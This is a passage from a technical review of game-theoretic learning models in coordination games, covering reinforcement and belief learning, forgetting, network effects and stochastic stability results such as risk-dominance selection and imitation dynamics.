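Summing treats each remembered round as further evidence, so a learner who remembers fewer rounds chooses less decisively. Summing also makes learners more decisive as they gain experience. With λ = 0.2, φ = 0.9 and no starting attractions, a summing learner has an effective accuracy of 0.2 after one round, 0.8 after five and 1.3 after ten, approaching a limit of 2. This could help explain why estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment, even if people's underlying accuracy stays the same.

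With averaging, the attraction is an estimate of an option's payoff. An estimate based on the last five rounds need not be smaller than one based on the last fifty. If people discard old rounds on purpose because they think their opponent has changed, as Camerer and colleagues suggest, they have no obvious reason to respond less strongly to the rounds they still remember. Averaging seems to describe that kind of forgetting better.

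The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, fitted both kinds of model to nine tasks in which students repeatedly guessed which of two events would occur. An averaging model with two fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.0012, against 0.0017 for the best of several summing models with five. But when they used the fitted models to predict behaviour in twelve earlier games, that summing model had the lower error, 0.0071 against 0.0095. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the averaging model also included a strategy for avoiding losses and the summing models judged payoffs against a moving reference point.

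Fits of EWA itself give values of κ from 0.15 to 0.99 in the results that Galla and Farmer cite, and Camerer and Ho's estimates also range from summing to averaging. At intermediate values, forgetting lowers effective accuracy, but by less than in Guo's model. Even at κ = 0, a short memory gives each round more weight, which adds random swings that equations of average play leave out.

### Learners who ignore forgone payoffs

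Pure reinforcement learning (η = 0) is awkward to express in equations of average play. Pangallo and colleagues point out that a learner who plays many rounds before updating will probably have tried both options, so it is unclear which payoffs are forgone. Guo credits each option in proportion to how often the player chooses it plus η times how often the player doesn't.

In Guo's game, suppose two identical reinforcement learners each choose D with probability p. D earns 1 + p whenever a player chooses it, and C earns 4 − 6p. New payoffs then change D's lead over C at the rate

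p(1 + p) − (1 − p)(4 − 6p)

Adding a constant s to every payoff adds s(2p − 1) to this rate, or (1 − η)·s(2p − 1) for other values of η. As in round-by-round play, a positive constant therefore pushes the player further toward whichever action they already choose more often, unless the player is a belief learner.

Adding the same amount to every payoff can determine whether reinforcement learners are able to sustain the efficient outcome. At k = 0.5, they have a single rest point in the original game, where they choose D 60% of the time. If every payoff is 3 higher, they can also settle near C, where they choose D only 4% of the time. Belief learners choose D 76% of the time in both versions. To sustain the efficient outcome, reinforcement learners need an effective accuracy of 0.69 in the original game, 0.36 with 3 added to every payoff and 1.23 with 1.5 subtracted.

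These figures are for summing learners, but averaging alone does not remove the effect. When η = 0, the averaging version of EWA records a zero for an option in each round the player does not choose it, so an unused option's score fades. In the basic averaging model that Erev and colleagues describe, an unused option's score does not change. Adding a constant to all payoffs then raises both averages equally, and choices stay the same if the starting scores rise by the same amount. Psychologists call the first treatment of old scores decay and the second interference, and Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008) compare learning models of both kinds.

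People do respond to constants added to their payoffs, though not in the way these equations imply. In an earlier experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Erev, students guessed in each of 500 trials which of two events would occur, one of which had a 70% chance. They were slower to learn to choose the more likely event when a guess earned 4 or 0 points than when it earned 2 or −2. Erev and colleagues then compared payoffs of 6 or 2 with payoffs of −2 or −6 and found no significant difference, although the constant separating the two sets of payoffs was four times as large.

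They also had 56 students play a two-option game in which one player's gain was the other's loss. Students with payoffs of 0.5 and −0.5 chose the option that had paid better so far in 68% of rounds, compared with 63% for those with payoffs of 1 and 0. The results support the idea that people persist more in a poor choice when it never produces a loss, but not the idea that this effect keeps growing with the constant. None of these tasks was a coordination game.

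### What accurate reinforcement learners can sustain

Guo's Proposition 3 covers the opposite extreme from heavy noise, where accuracy is very high or forgetting is very slow. Players then end up choosing one option almost all the time. A player sticks with an option if it pays more than η times what the other option would have paid. For a belief learner, the option must be the better reply, while for a reinforcement learner it only needs to pay more than zero on average.

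Guo writes z for the payoff from matching on C and w for matching on D. A player who chooses C while the other chooses D gets y, and the one choosing D gets x. The proposition turns on whether wz is greater or less than xy:

- If wz > xy, accurate learners can sustain every strict Nash equilibrium on a network, and sometimes other patterns as well. The less attention they pay to forgone payoffs, the more patterns they can sustain.
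- If wz < xy, they can sustain only Nash equilibria, and perhaps not all of them. Paying less attention to forgone payoffs can then reduce the number.

The condition is easier to interpret when the opponent's play makes the player indifferent between C and D. Both options then have an expected payoff of (wz − xy)/(w + z − x − y). If this payoff is positive, it reinforces whichever option the learner is using, so the learner keeps its current choice even when the other is somewhat better. If it is negative, the learner abandons an option that is still the better reply.

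In Guo's game, the payoff at indifference is 10/7, about 1.43. Subtracting 1.5 from every payoff makes this payoff negative and reverses the condition. To keep its current option, an accurate player needs the following share of its neighbours to be playing it too.

| Learner and payoffs | Neighbours at C needed to keep C | Neighbours at D needed to keep D |
|---|---|---|
| Belief learner, any constant | over 57% | over 43% |
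| Reinforcement learner, original payoffs | over 33% | none |
| Reinforcement learner, 3 added | none | none |
| Reinforcement learner, 1.5 subtracted | over 58% | over 50% |

With 3 added to each payoff, two reinforcement learners can remain mismatched. The one choosing C gets 1 each round and the one choosing D gets 4. Each would get 7 if both chose C, or 5 if both chose D. But because both current payoffs are positive, neither player becomes less inclined to repeat their choice. The mismatch lasts only if the player choosing C weights forgone payoffs by less than 0.2, because D would have given that player 5 instead of 1.

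Inattention to forgone payoffs therefore helps sustain both C and D, so the outcome depends more on the players' initial leanings. For two accurate learners with the same initial leaning, the dividing point in the original game is 43% for belief learners and 46% for reinforcement learners. Adding 3 to the payoffs raises the reinforcement learners' dividing point to 48%. Larger constants bring it closer to 50% but never to 50%, so a pair that starts undecided still goes to D.

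Guo assumes that both matching payoffs are positive, which guarantees that accurate learners can sustain all-C and all-D. An appendix interprets zero as the player's aspiration level, the payoff above which an option becomes more attractive. If both players in the original game aspire to 3 per round, matching on D yields less than they aspire to, so accurate reinforcement learners cannot settle on D. They can settle on C, but they may also keep mixing, choosing D about 72% of the time.

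### How one forgetful player can shelter the efficient option

Noise has a different effect when it is spread unevenly across players. Guo illustrates this in Proposition 4 with the earlier network of six belief learners in two linked triangles, where C pays 3 if matched and −5 if not, and D pays 2 if matched and 0 if not. Every player has λ = 2. Guo first gives all six a forgetting rate of 0.5, then raises it to 15 for one of the two players who connect the triangles, and finally raises it for everyone.

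| Players with a forgetting rate of 15 | Number of stable outcomes | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | All choose C, or all choose D |
| One end of the joining link | 3 | Mostly C everywhere, mostly D everywhere, or one triangle at each |
| All six | 1 | All favour D, choosing it 82% to 90% of the time |

In the additional outcome, the forgetful player's own triangle plays D and the other triangle plays C. Accurate players could not sustain this division. C is the better reply in this game only if more than 70% of a player's neighbours choose it, and only two of the three neighbours of the player on the C side of the link do. That player would earn a total of 1 from C and 2 from D. Once that player switched to D, the rest of the triangle would follow.

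The forgetful player favours D but chooses C 18% of the time. The player across the link then has an average of 2.18 neighbours choosing C, or 73%. With these errors, C earns that player about 2.4 and D about 1.6, so the triangle stays at C and D does not spread to it from the players on the other side.

Solving the equations with Guo's settings for the other players shows that the divided outcome exists only if the linking player's forgetting rate is at least about 14, or 28 times everyone else's. Guo gets the same three outcomes by lowering that player's accuracy from 2 to 0.06 without changing its memory. If players averaged their payoffs, low accuracy could still have this effect, but forgetting could not.

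### Whose starting preferences matter

When several outcomes are stable, the players' starting attractions determine which one they reach, and some players' attractions count for more than others'. Guo analyses this in a game where both matching outcomes give the same payoff and neither option has an advantage. If everyone starts close to indifferent and indifference is unstable, a weighted sum of the players' starting leanings determines which option the population comes to favour.

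The weights are the left eigenvector, for the largest eigenvalue, of the matrix that describes how a small change in each player's leaning affects everyone's leanings. A player's weight falls as the player's forgetting rate rises. It increases with accuracy if the player is a belief learner, or if the payoffs for matching and failing to match add up to more than zero. Accuracy matters because other players learn about someone's leaning only through that person's choices, and an inaccurate player's choices barely reflect it. For two belief learners with equal forgetting rates, the weights are proportional to the square roots of their accuracies, so a player who is four times as accurate has twice the influence.

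A player's weight also depends on their position in the network. In Guo's example, one player is linked to two others, who are not linked to each other. The central player has a weight of 0.32, while an outer player with the same accuracy and memory has 0.15. The other outer player, who is twice as accurate and forgets half as fast, has 0.53. If the first two players begin with leanings of 0.1 toward D and the third with 0.18 toward C, the unweighted sum is toward D, but the weighted sum is toward C and all three end up at C.

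Guo tested the weights in 100,000 simulations on random networks of 100 players. Nearly all populations came to favour a single option, and the weights predicted which one about 85% of the time. The predictions were correct in 98% of cases when starting leanings were nearly neutral and in about 80% when the leanings varied most. Being more accurate than others made a clear difference mainly when average accuracy was low.

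Guo suggests extending the method to unequal options by measuring leanings from an unstable rest point at which players favour the risk-dominant option. But in the two-player running example, the players favour C at the unstable point. With λ = 1 and ψ = 0.5, they choose D only 40% of the time there, and C's attraction exceeds D's by about 0.41. Two players who start near this point reach C only if C's average lead is larger than this gap, so C needs an initial lead as well as influential supporters.

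A population in which many people initially favour D can still end at C if the noise is concentrated among D's supporters. In Guo's Proposition 6, accuracy eventually rises without limit, but players may differ in accuracy early on. Suppose that C's supporters are accurate and have long memories, while D's supporters are at first so inaccurate and forgetful that they choose each option about half the time. With the payoffs of the two-player example, D is normally the better reply once 3/7 of a player's neighbours favour it. Because D's supporters now play D only about half the time, that threshold doubles to 6/7. C can then spread to everyone unless there is a group of D's supporters in which each member has at least 6/7 of their neighbours inside the group. If everyone is inaccurate for long enough at the start, the whole population ends at D, even if all of them began by favouring C.

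## Random-process models: where play spends its time in the long run

In the equations of average play, a pair that reaches a stable outcome never leaves it. Actual choices vary from round to round, however, and an unlikely run of them can move a pair from one basin into the other. If players always have some chance of choosing either option, a pair at C or D will eventually leave it, and the starting point stops mattering once enough time has passed.

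The long-run, or stationary, distribution is the share of rounds that play spends at each outcome. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, explain that there is exactly one such distribution when play can get from any state to any other. With two outcomes, C and D, we can calculate it from the fact that, over a long stretch, play must leave C about as often as it returns. If a pair leaves C with a chance of 1 in 100 per round and D with a chance of 1 in 900, it spends 90% of its time at D.

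As the random disturbances shrink toward zero, the chance of leaving each of the two outcomes also goes to zero, but usually one falls much faster than the other. Play then spends nearly all its time at the outcome that is harder to leave, which is the only stochastically stable one.

### Counting mistakes

Two papers from 1993 established the approach. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which the more successful option spreads, but in every period some players may "mutate", switching to another option at random. When everyone in Guo's game plays C, about 3/7 of the players must err at the same time before the rest want to follow them, compared with about 4/7 when everyone plays D.

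In a simple version with ten players, each player aims every round for the better reply to the previous round's shares, counted over all ten players, but plays the other option by mistake with a fixed probability. It takes five mistakes in one round to leave C and six to leave D.

| Chance of a mistake | Average wait to leave C | Average wait to leave D | Share of time aiming for D |
|---|---|---|---|
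| 30% | 7 rounds | 21 rounds | 76% |
| 10% | 612 rounds | 6,800 rounds | 92% |
| 1% | 41 million rounds | 4.9 billion rounds | 99.2% |

When players make mistakes with a small probability e, the chance of leaving C is roughly proportional to e⁵ and the chance of leaving D to e⁶. The ratio of the second chance to the first shrinks with e, so the share of time spent at D approaches 100% as e approaches zero. With 100 players, the exponents are 43 and 58, and the ratio shrinks like e¹⁵. The exponents depend only on where the players become indifferent between C and D and so, like risk dominance, only on payoff differences.

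Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, added memory to the same kind of model. Different people play the game in turn, and each replies to an incomplete sample of others' recent choices, occasionally making a mistake. If a player samples ten past choices, five mistaken Ds are enough to make D the better reply, while it takes six mistaken Cs to make C the better reply. The mistakes can happen in different rounds, as long as they are close enough together that a player still sees them all. Larger samples require more mistakes in both directions, so people who look further back stay longer at whatever outcome they have reached. Young's general theorem can also be used to find the stochastically stable outcome in larger games. In a symmetric two-option game, that outcome is the risk-dominant one.

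Counting mistakes doesn't distinguish the outcomes when very few are needed to end them. If two players respond only to each other's latest choice, one mistake can end either outcome, so players who err with the same probability in every situation spend equal time at C and at D. To separate the outcomes in such a small group, a model must account for the fact that some mistakes reduce a player's payoff more than others.

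### When costly mistakes are rarer

In Lawrence Blume's 1993 model, players make logit choices. In each round, one randomly chosen player looks at the others' current choices and picks an option with the usual logit probabilities, while everyone else keeps their choice. In terms of the learning rule used so far, this player gives full attention to forgone payoffs and has no memory beyond the present.

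Suppose both players in Guo's game are at C. A player who gets to revise would lose 3 by moving to D, and does so with probability 1/(1 + e^3λ). The same player would return to C from the resulting mismatch with probability e^3λ/(1 + e^3λ). The return is e^3λ times as likely as the departure, so in the long run play spends e^3λ times as long at C as at that mismatch. A player would lose 4 by leaving D when both are at D, so by the same reasoning play spends e^4λ times as long at D as at either mismatch.

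One number for each state summarizes these comparisons: 4 for both-at-D, 3 for both-at-C and 0 for each mismatch. Whenever one player changes option, this number changes by the same amount as that player's own payoff, so game theorists call it an exact potential. The share of time in a state is proportional to exp(λ × potential), a formula physicists call the Gibbs distribution.

| Accuracy λ | Both at D | Both at C | Mismatched | Average rounds from C to D | At D 100 rounds after starting at C |
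|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 32% | 14% | 13 | 53% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 3% | 44 | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | under 0.01% | 16,200 | 0.6% |

The potential is higher at D than at C, even though C gives each player twice the payoff. This is because the potential depends only on what players lose by switching alone, and players at D would get C's higher payoff only by switching together.

### More noise, less time at the safe outcome

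In this table, more noise (lower λ) reduces the share of time spent at the risk-dominant outcome. The ratio of time at D to time at C is e^λ, which is about 20 at λ = 3 but only 1.6 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0, the players choose each option with equal probability, so both play D a quarter of the time. The phrase "noise selects the risk-dominant option" is therefore misleading for this model. Without noise, play would never leave its first outcome, but D's advantage is greatest when there is very little noise.

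The long-run distribution does not depend on where a pair starts. When accuracy is high, it already puts nearly all its weight on D, so more noise can only reduce that weight. In the equations of average play, the effect of noise depends on the starting point. Large errors remove the efficient outcome and make D more common for a pair that begins at C, but they make D less common for a pair that begins at D. The two results seem to conflict mainly because they cover different starting points.

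The last column of the table takes the starting point into account. After 100 rounds, a pair that began at C is far more likely to be at D with λ = 1 than with λ = 3, because accurate players hardly ever leave C in so short a time. The chance is lower again with λ = 0.5, because the players also leave D easily. Over a limited time, a pair that starts at the efficient outcome is therefore most likely to end up at D when noise is moderate.

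Players in Blume's model also respond to an actual choice, whereas the smoothed equations replace it with a mixture of Cs and Ds. A player who sees a C is likely to answer with C, so some long stretches of matching on C occur in Blume's model even at λ = 0.5. C is hardly stable there either, since a pair leaves it after 13 rounds on average at that λ, but pairs keep returning to it.

### What happens when players revise together

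Blume's formula requires that only one player revise at a time. If both players in Guo's game revise in every round, each reacts to a choice that the other may be about to change. Suppose both are choosing C and one plays D by mistake. In the next round, the player who erred sees a C and returns to C, while the other sees a D and switches to D. They can keep choosing different options in this way for many rounds.

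With two players, each still chooses D as often as under one-at-a-time revision, which is 72.5% of the time at λ = 1, but their choices in any given round are now statistically independent. At λ = 1 they therefore match on D in 53% of rounds instead of 71%, match on C in 8% instead of 26%, and fail to match in 40% instead of 3%. At λ = 3 they match on D in 91% of rounds. D remains the only stochastically stable outcome, although a long record of play would look much less coordinated than under one-at-a-time revision.

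This agreement about D is not guaranteed in other games. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) worked out which states are stochastically stable for any pattern of revision opportunities. They found that logit players need not settle on the outcome with the highest potential if the game lacks an exact potential, and examined how much selection depends on who revises when. In a later paper, they called Blume's original selection of the highest potential a "knife-edge result".

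A game with unequal stakes has no exact potential. When players revise one at a time and with very high accuracy, a pair leaves an outcome through the mistake with the smallest loss. In the game built earlier from Zhang's conditions, that loss is 3 at C and 7 at D, so play spends nearly all its time at D, although the path of slowly rising accuracy leads to C. If the losses at D were 40 and 2 instead of 14 and 7, D would still be risk-dominant, with a product of losses of 80 against 78 at C. But the smallest loss would then be at D, and the pair would spend most of its time at C.

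Making players smarter changes the outcome less than one might expect. Nax and Newton study players who reason in levels. A level-1 player expects the others to repeat their current choices, a level-2 player expects them to reply to those choices, and so on. Higher-level reasoning can make behaviour worse in the short run. Suppose one level-2 player is at C and another is at D. Each expects the other to switch, so neither does, and they stay mismatched until one of them makes a mistake.

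Nax and Newton prove that the long-run prediction is still the same at every level of reasoning, provided that the outcome is risk-dominant in a generalised sense. In Guo's game, this condition is the familiar coin-tosser comparison. The result holds even if levels differ between players and change over time. But if some players choose entirely at random, several outcomes can be stochastically stable.

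### Learners whose memories fade

Blume's players remember nothing, and Young's remember a fixed stretch of the past. The players in Williams (2018), *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, are closer to the learners in the earlier sections. Each of the two players has a belief about how often the other chooses each option. After every round, that belief moves a constant fraction of the way toward what the other player just did. This fraction is 1 − φ, the share of old experience lost each round, so Williams's players are weighted belief learners who average past experience.

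The noise comes from random shocks to payoffs. Each player privately sees a shock to the payoff of each of their options, then takes the option that looks best. One family of shock distributions produces logit choice, and the normal distribution produces a similar rule called probit. In most models of stochastic stability, the disturbances vanish in the limit, but Williams keeps the payoff shocks at a fixed size and lets forgetting become slower and slower instead.

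These learners can leave an outcome, however long they have been there, because they give new rounds a constant weight and so gradually forget old ones. A recent run of unusual choices can therefore always move their beliefs noticeably. In ordinary fictitious play, the hundredth round counts for only a hundredth of the belief, and later rounds count for even less, so beliefs settle permanently at one outcome or the other, depending on the start and on early luck.

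To find how likely an escape is, Williams assigns a cost to every path that beliefs might take. Suppose a player's current beliefs imply a probability G of choosing D, but the player actually chooses it with frequency f over a stretch of rounds. The cost per round is

I(f, G) = f·ln(f/G) + (1 − f)·ln[(1 − f)/(1 − G)]

This is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how surprising the stretch is. It is zero when f = G, so beliefs that drift in their normal direction cost nothing. To leave an outcome, the players must pay for a run of surprising choices that takes their beliefs to the dividing point, after which normal learning carries them to the other outcome. If V is the smallest total cost of such a run, the average escape time is approximately

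constant × exp[V/(1 − φ)]

The time is measured in units of 1/(1 − φ) rounds, so escape times grow exponentially as forgetting slows. When each round carries little weight, beliefs move only if the surprising choices continue for a long time.

Williams's Theorem 5.1 states that in symmetric two-option games with two stable outcomes, the risk-dominant one is stochastically stable. The printed proof turns a power into a product at one step, but there is a simple reason to expect the result. If options C and D have the same expected payoff against an opponent who picks each with equal probability, then by symmetry play is equally likely to leave either outcome. Adding a bonus to D's payoffs makes D risk-dominant, and players become more likely to choose it whatever they believe about their opponent. Runs of Ds become more likely and runs of Cs less likely, so play is more likely to leave C than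 to leave D.

The numerical example is a stag hunt in which matching on the efficient option pays 4 and matching on the risk-dominant one pays 3. If the players mismatch, the one who chose the efficient option gets 0 and the other gets 2. Without noise, a player is indifferent between the two options when the opponent has a 40% chance of choosing the risk-dominant one. The middle columns below give players' beliefs about that chance at the efficient outcome and at the dividing point. For normal shocks, σ is the standard deviation of the random part of the payoff gap.

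| Payoff shocks | Belief at the efficient outcome | Belief at the dividing point | Cost of leaving the efficient outcome | Cost of leaving the risk-dominant outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.279 | 3.712 |
| Normal, σ = 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.344 | 1.432 | 6.699 |
| Normal, σ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 3.168 | 11.681 |
| Logit, λ = 5 | 0.000 | 0.381 | 2.023 | 5.729 |
| Logit, λ = 10 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 4.515 | 11.663 |
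| Logit, λ = 20 | 0.000 | 0.396 | 9.280 | 22.296 |

In every row, the risk-dominant outcome is much harder to leave than the efficient one. But the normal and logit costs should not be compared with each other. Solving Williams's equations for the cost of leaving the efficient outcome reproduces the normal figures as totals for both players, but the logit figures appear to cover only one player and should be about twice as large.

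The escape time depends exponentially on the costs, so small differences in them matter a great deal. With σ = 1 and 10% of old experience lost each round, the exponential factor in the escape time is 16 for the efficient outcome and about 10¹⁶ for the risk-dominant one. The factor for the efficient outcome rises to 265 if players lose 5% per round, and exceeds a million if they lose 2%.

Williams simulated 1,000 pairs with σ = 1 and a 10% loss, starting each at the dividing point. After 100 rounds the pairs were split almost equally between the two outcomes, but after 5,000 rounds nearly all of them were at the risk-dominant one. The results at round 100 therefore reflected the basins of attraction and gave no sign of the long-run distribution.

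The table also shows that more noise makes pairs leave the efficient outcome sooner but weakens the long-run concentration on the risk-dominant outcome. Going from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1 divides the resistance to leaving the efficient outcome by eleven, so pairs that start there abandon it far sooner. The long-run concentration depends on the gap between the two outcomes' resistances, which falls from 8.5 to 3.4. Faster forgetting has the same two effects, since the gap is divided by the forgetting rate. At a 10% loss, the weakening is far too small to notice because the odds still favour the risk-dominant outcome by a factor of roughly e³⁴.

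Williams's limit assumes very slow forgetting, but the paper notes that Cheung and Friedman's 1997 estimates from experiments imply much faster forgetting. The costs may therefore predict exact waiting times poorly. In larger games, how mistakes arise can also change which outcome is selected, and Williams gives a three-option game in which the selected outcome differs from the one in Young's model.

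### How long the long run is

A prediction about long-run shares is of little use if play takes too long to reach them. Ten players who each err 1% of the time need 41 million rounds on average to leave C, and the wait grows exponentially with group size. With 100 players and the same error rate, it exceeds 10⁵⁶ rounds. Glenn Ellison raised this problem in 1993, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) repeats his warning that random errors can take an extremely long time to cause a switch.

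Ellison also showed that the wait can be short if people interact only with those near them. If the 100 players are on a circle and each plays Guo's game with two neighbours, D is the better reply when even one neighbour plays it, because half of the neighbours is more than 3/7. When two adjacent players mistakenly play D in the same round, both do best by staying at D, and from the next round D spreads by one player on each side per round. With a 1% error rate, an adjacent pair errs about once every 100 rounds, and the spread takes about 50 more. The size of the circle hardly matters, except that a larger one has more adjacent pairs that can start the spread.

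C can't spread in the same way. A player at the edge of a group of Cs has one neighbour playing each option, and half is less than the 4/7 that C needs, so the group shrinks from its edges. Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to D but not the move back, and this effect depends on whether the risk-dominant option can spread one player at a time.

Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed in 2013 that convergence can be fast even without local interaction, if the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. This is because average play itself moves to D when there is enough noise. In a large, fully mixed population of logit players without memory, the share at D follows the same rest-point equation as Guo's belief learners, with λ in place of λ/ψ. At λ = 1 the efficient outcome is stable, and the population leaves it only through a coincidence that becomes exponentially rarer as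 the population grows. At λ = 0.8 the efficient rest point no longer exists, so a population that starts entirely at C drifts to D without such a coincidence. The share at D passes 90% after each person has revised about 20 times, and it levels off at 95%.

Here the claims about removing the efficient outcome and about long-run shares support each other. Just below the threshold, play moves to D quickly and nearly everyone still ends up there. D's long-run share is higher well above the threshold, but a large, fully mixed population that starts at C may not reach D within any relevant period.

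### Networks of players with limited accuracy

Most results on Blume's model concern the limit of perfect accuracy. In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026) instead fix the accuracy and study how the network affects the share of time at full coordination. Each player plays a stag hunt with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Joining a risky task of difficulty θ earns 1 − θ if the neighbour also joins and −θ if not, while staying out earns 0.

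When θ is between 0 and 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to join and also for both to stay out. Joining is the efficient option. It is also risk-dominant if θ is below 1/2, while staying out is risk-dominant if θ is above 1/2. Guo's game has the same payoff differences as this one with θ = 4/7, once accuracy is divided by seven to allow for the larger stakes.

Wang and colleagues prove that the share of time in which everyone plays the risk-dominant option rises with accuracy. On networks where all players have the same number of neighbours, it also rises with that number. More generally, adding a link between any two unconnected players raises it. For the better-connected players in Guo's network, an extra link has much the same effect as greater accuracy.

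Whether extra links help the players depends on the game. Wang and colleagues present them as a way to improve coordination, and their numerical examples use θ = 0.3, where the risk-dominant option is also the efficient one. When θ is above 1/2, the same theorems imply that extra links increase the time everyone spends at the safe, poorer option. In Guo's game, a denser network therefore keeps players of limited accuracy all at D for more of the time.

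Wang and colleagues also conclude that the accuracy needed for a given level of coordination is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours, K, but their proof gives only an upper bound proportional to 1/K. For 14 players in Guo's game to spend 95% of their time all at D, the bound on the accuracy, λ, is 5.6 on a circle and 0.86 when everyone is linked to everyone. The exact values are well below the bound, at about 0.78 and 0.11. In this example the needed accuracy does fall roughly in line with 1/K, by a factor of 7.2 while K rises by a factor of 6.5.

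Wang and colleagues find that spreading a fixed number of links as evenly as possible among players maximises the time spent at the risk-dominant outcome. They prove this for very low accuracy. For moderate accuracy, they show only that even networks have the highest lower bound on this time, and they leave open whether these networks are exactly optimal. In an example with 14 players and 42 links, the even network did better than the randomly generated uneven ones they compared it with.

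The claim that the result also holds for very large networks at any accuracy is less secure. The argument assumes that the potential follows a bell curve across all possible patterns of choices. This describes typical patterns well, but accurate players spend most of their time in very atypical ones, such as everybody choosing the same option. In a network of fixed size, the share of time spent at the risk-dominant outcome rises toward one as accuracy increases, but the approximation implies that it eventually falls toward zero.

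## Models in which mistakes favour the efficient option

The long-run results that favour D depend on assumptions about how players make mistakes and judge their options. Under other assumptions, which are at least as plausible in some settings, players can spend most of their time playing C, the efficient option.

### When mistakes are rarer at one outcome

In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that if the chance of a mistake may vary freely between situations, a model can select any stable outcome. In the earlier example of ten players in Guo's game, leaving C takes five simultaneous mistakes and leaving D takes six. If players err 10% of the time at D but only 1% of the time at C, they stay at C for 41 million rounds on average and at D for 6,800, so they spend over 99.9% of their time at C.

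Stochastic stability depends on how fast the two error rates vanish. If players err with probability e at D and e² at C, the chance of leaving D shrinks like e⁶ and the chance of leaving C like e¹⁰, so only C is stochastically stable. A fixed ratio between the rates does not have this effect. If players always err a tenth as often at C as at D, D is still the stochastically stable outcome, because leaving it takes one more mistake than leaving C. But D gets the larger share of time only once the error rate at D is below about 1 in 80,000, so at any error rate an experimenter could measure, these players would spend most of their time at C.

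A modeller who can choose the error rates can therefore get any answer, so the rates need a justification. Blume later found a condition under which learning still leads to the risk-dominant outcome. Myatt and Wallace (2002) call this condition "skew symmetry" in *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents*. It requires the chance of a mistake to depend only on how much payoff the mistake gives up, not on which option is better. Equally likely mistakes, logit errors and probit errors all meet this condition.

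Guo's game shows why the condition works. If a large population starts at C and players revise one at a time, the loss from a mistaken D falls steadily from 3 to 0 as the share playing D rises from zero to 3/7. If the population starts at D, the loss from a mistaken C falls at the same rate, but from 4 to 0. Leaving D therefore takes mistakes with the same losses as those needed to leave C, plus some at the start with larger losses. If equal losses make mistakes equally unlikely, D must be harder to leave, whatever the exact link between losses and errors.

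### Mistakes that come from varied tastes

Myatt and Wallace replace mistakes with differences in taste. In their model, one player at a time leaves the population, and a newcomer arrives whose payoffs differ randomly from the average. The newcomer looks at what the others are playing and picks the option with the higher personal payoff. A newcomer with an unusual dislike of the prevailing option will choose the other one.

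A player's gain from matching is random, and in Guo's game it averages 3 at C and 4 at D. If the gains at C and D vary equally from person to person, D is the only stochastically stable outcome. If people differ more in how much they value matching on D, newcomers who reject D turn up more often, which can outweigh its higher average. With two players, the outcome with the larger average gain relative to its standard deviation is stochastically stable. C is therefore stable once the standard deviation of the gain at D is more than 4/3 times that at C.

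In larger populations, both the number of contrary choices and the difficulty of each one matter. Myatt and Wallace call these the width and depth of a basin. To measure depth at each step, they divide the average payoff gap by its standard deviation and square the result. They then add up the depths to get the basin's "volume", and the outcome with the larger volume is selected. In a very large population playing Guo's game, if the two gains vary independently, selection switches to C when the gain at D varies about 1.7 times as much as the gain at C. This threshold is higher than for two players because D's basin is also wider, and width makes no difference in a pair.

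These results hold when tastes vary only slightly. If tastes vary enough, only one resting point remains, and Myatt and Wallace show that more than half of the players choose the risk-dominant option there, even if the gains vary unequally. A population with strongly unequal tastes can therefore spend nearly all its time at C when the variation is small, but have no resting point near C when the variation is large.

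### Copying whoever earned most

People may copy someone who did well instead of working out which option is better on average. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that such copying can lead to the efficient outcome when players meet random partners.

Suppose ten players are randomly paired in each round to play Guo's game. Except for occasional mistakes, everyone copies the option of the previous round's highest earner. If all ten are at D and two play C by mistake, those two may be paired with each other. They then earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the whole population switches to C. Leaving C is much harder because any pair that still matches on C has the highest payoff in the population, so mistakes have to break up all five pairs in the same round.

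| Rule, with mistakes 1% of the time | Average wait to leave C | Average wait to leave D |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply to the last round's shares | 41 million rounds | 4.9 billion rounds |
| Copy the last round's best earner | 320 million rounds | 2,000 rounds |

The contrast grows with the population, since two mistakes are always enough to leave D, while leaving C takes at least one mistake in every pair. The result depends on who happens to meet whom. If all ten players met one another before anyone revised their choice, the two who chose C would average −1.33 and the others 1.78, so nobody would copy the two.

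In 2008 Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer found that efficient behaviour can spread through a network of fixed neighbours if players can also see the payoffs of people they do not play with. Suppose everyone on a large circle plays D with two neighbours, except for three adjacent players who play C. The middle one earns 8 in total and the outer two earn 2 each. The D players next to this group earn 3 and all other D players earn 4. A D player at the border who sees only the immediate neighbours has no reason to change. One who can see two places away sees the player earning 8 and copies C, so the group grows by one player on each side per round.

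If players had chosen better replies instead of imitating, D would have spread on the same circle. For D to take over from C among these imitators, mistakes would have to break up every run of three Cs, which would require at least a third of the players to make mistakes at once.

### Learners who leave when they are dissatisfied

Players can reach the efficient outcome even without knowing who earned most. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), players occasionally compare their recent average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. If the total falls short, the player copies the option of a randomly chosen person, with a small chance of copying wrongly. Low-paying outcomes are less stable because they leave more players dissatisfied.

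For example, suppose that in Guo's game the chance of abandoning an option falls linearly from 95% at a payoff of −2 to 5% at a payoff of 4.

| What the population plays | Chance that a C player abandons C | Chance that a D player abandons D |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all C | 5% | 50% |
| Nearly all D | 95% | 35% |

When nearly everyone plays C, a D player is ten times as likely to switch as a C player, compared with only 2.7 times for a C player relative to a D player when nearly everyone plays D. C's basin of attraction is narrower than D's, but much harder to leave when nearly everyone plays C.

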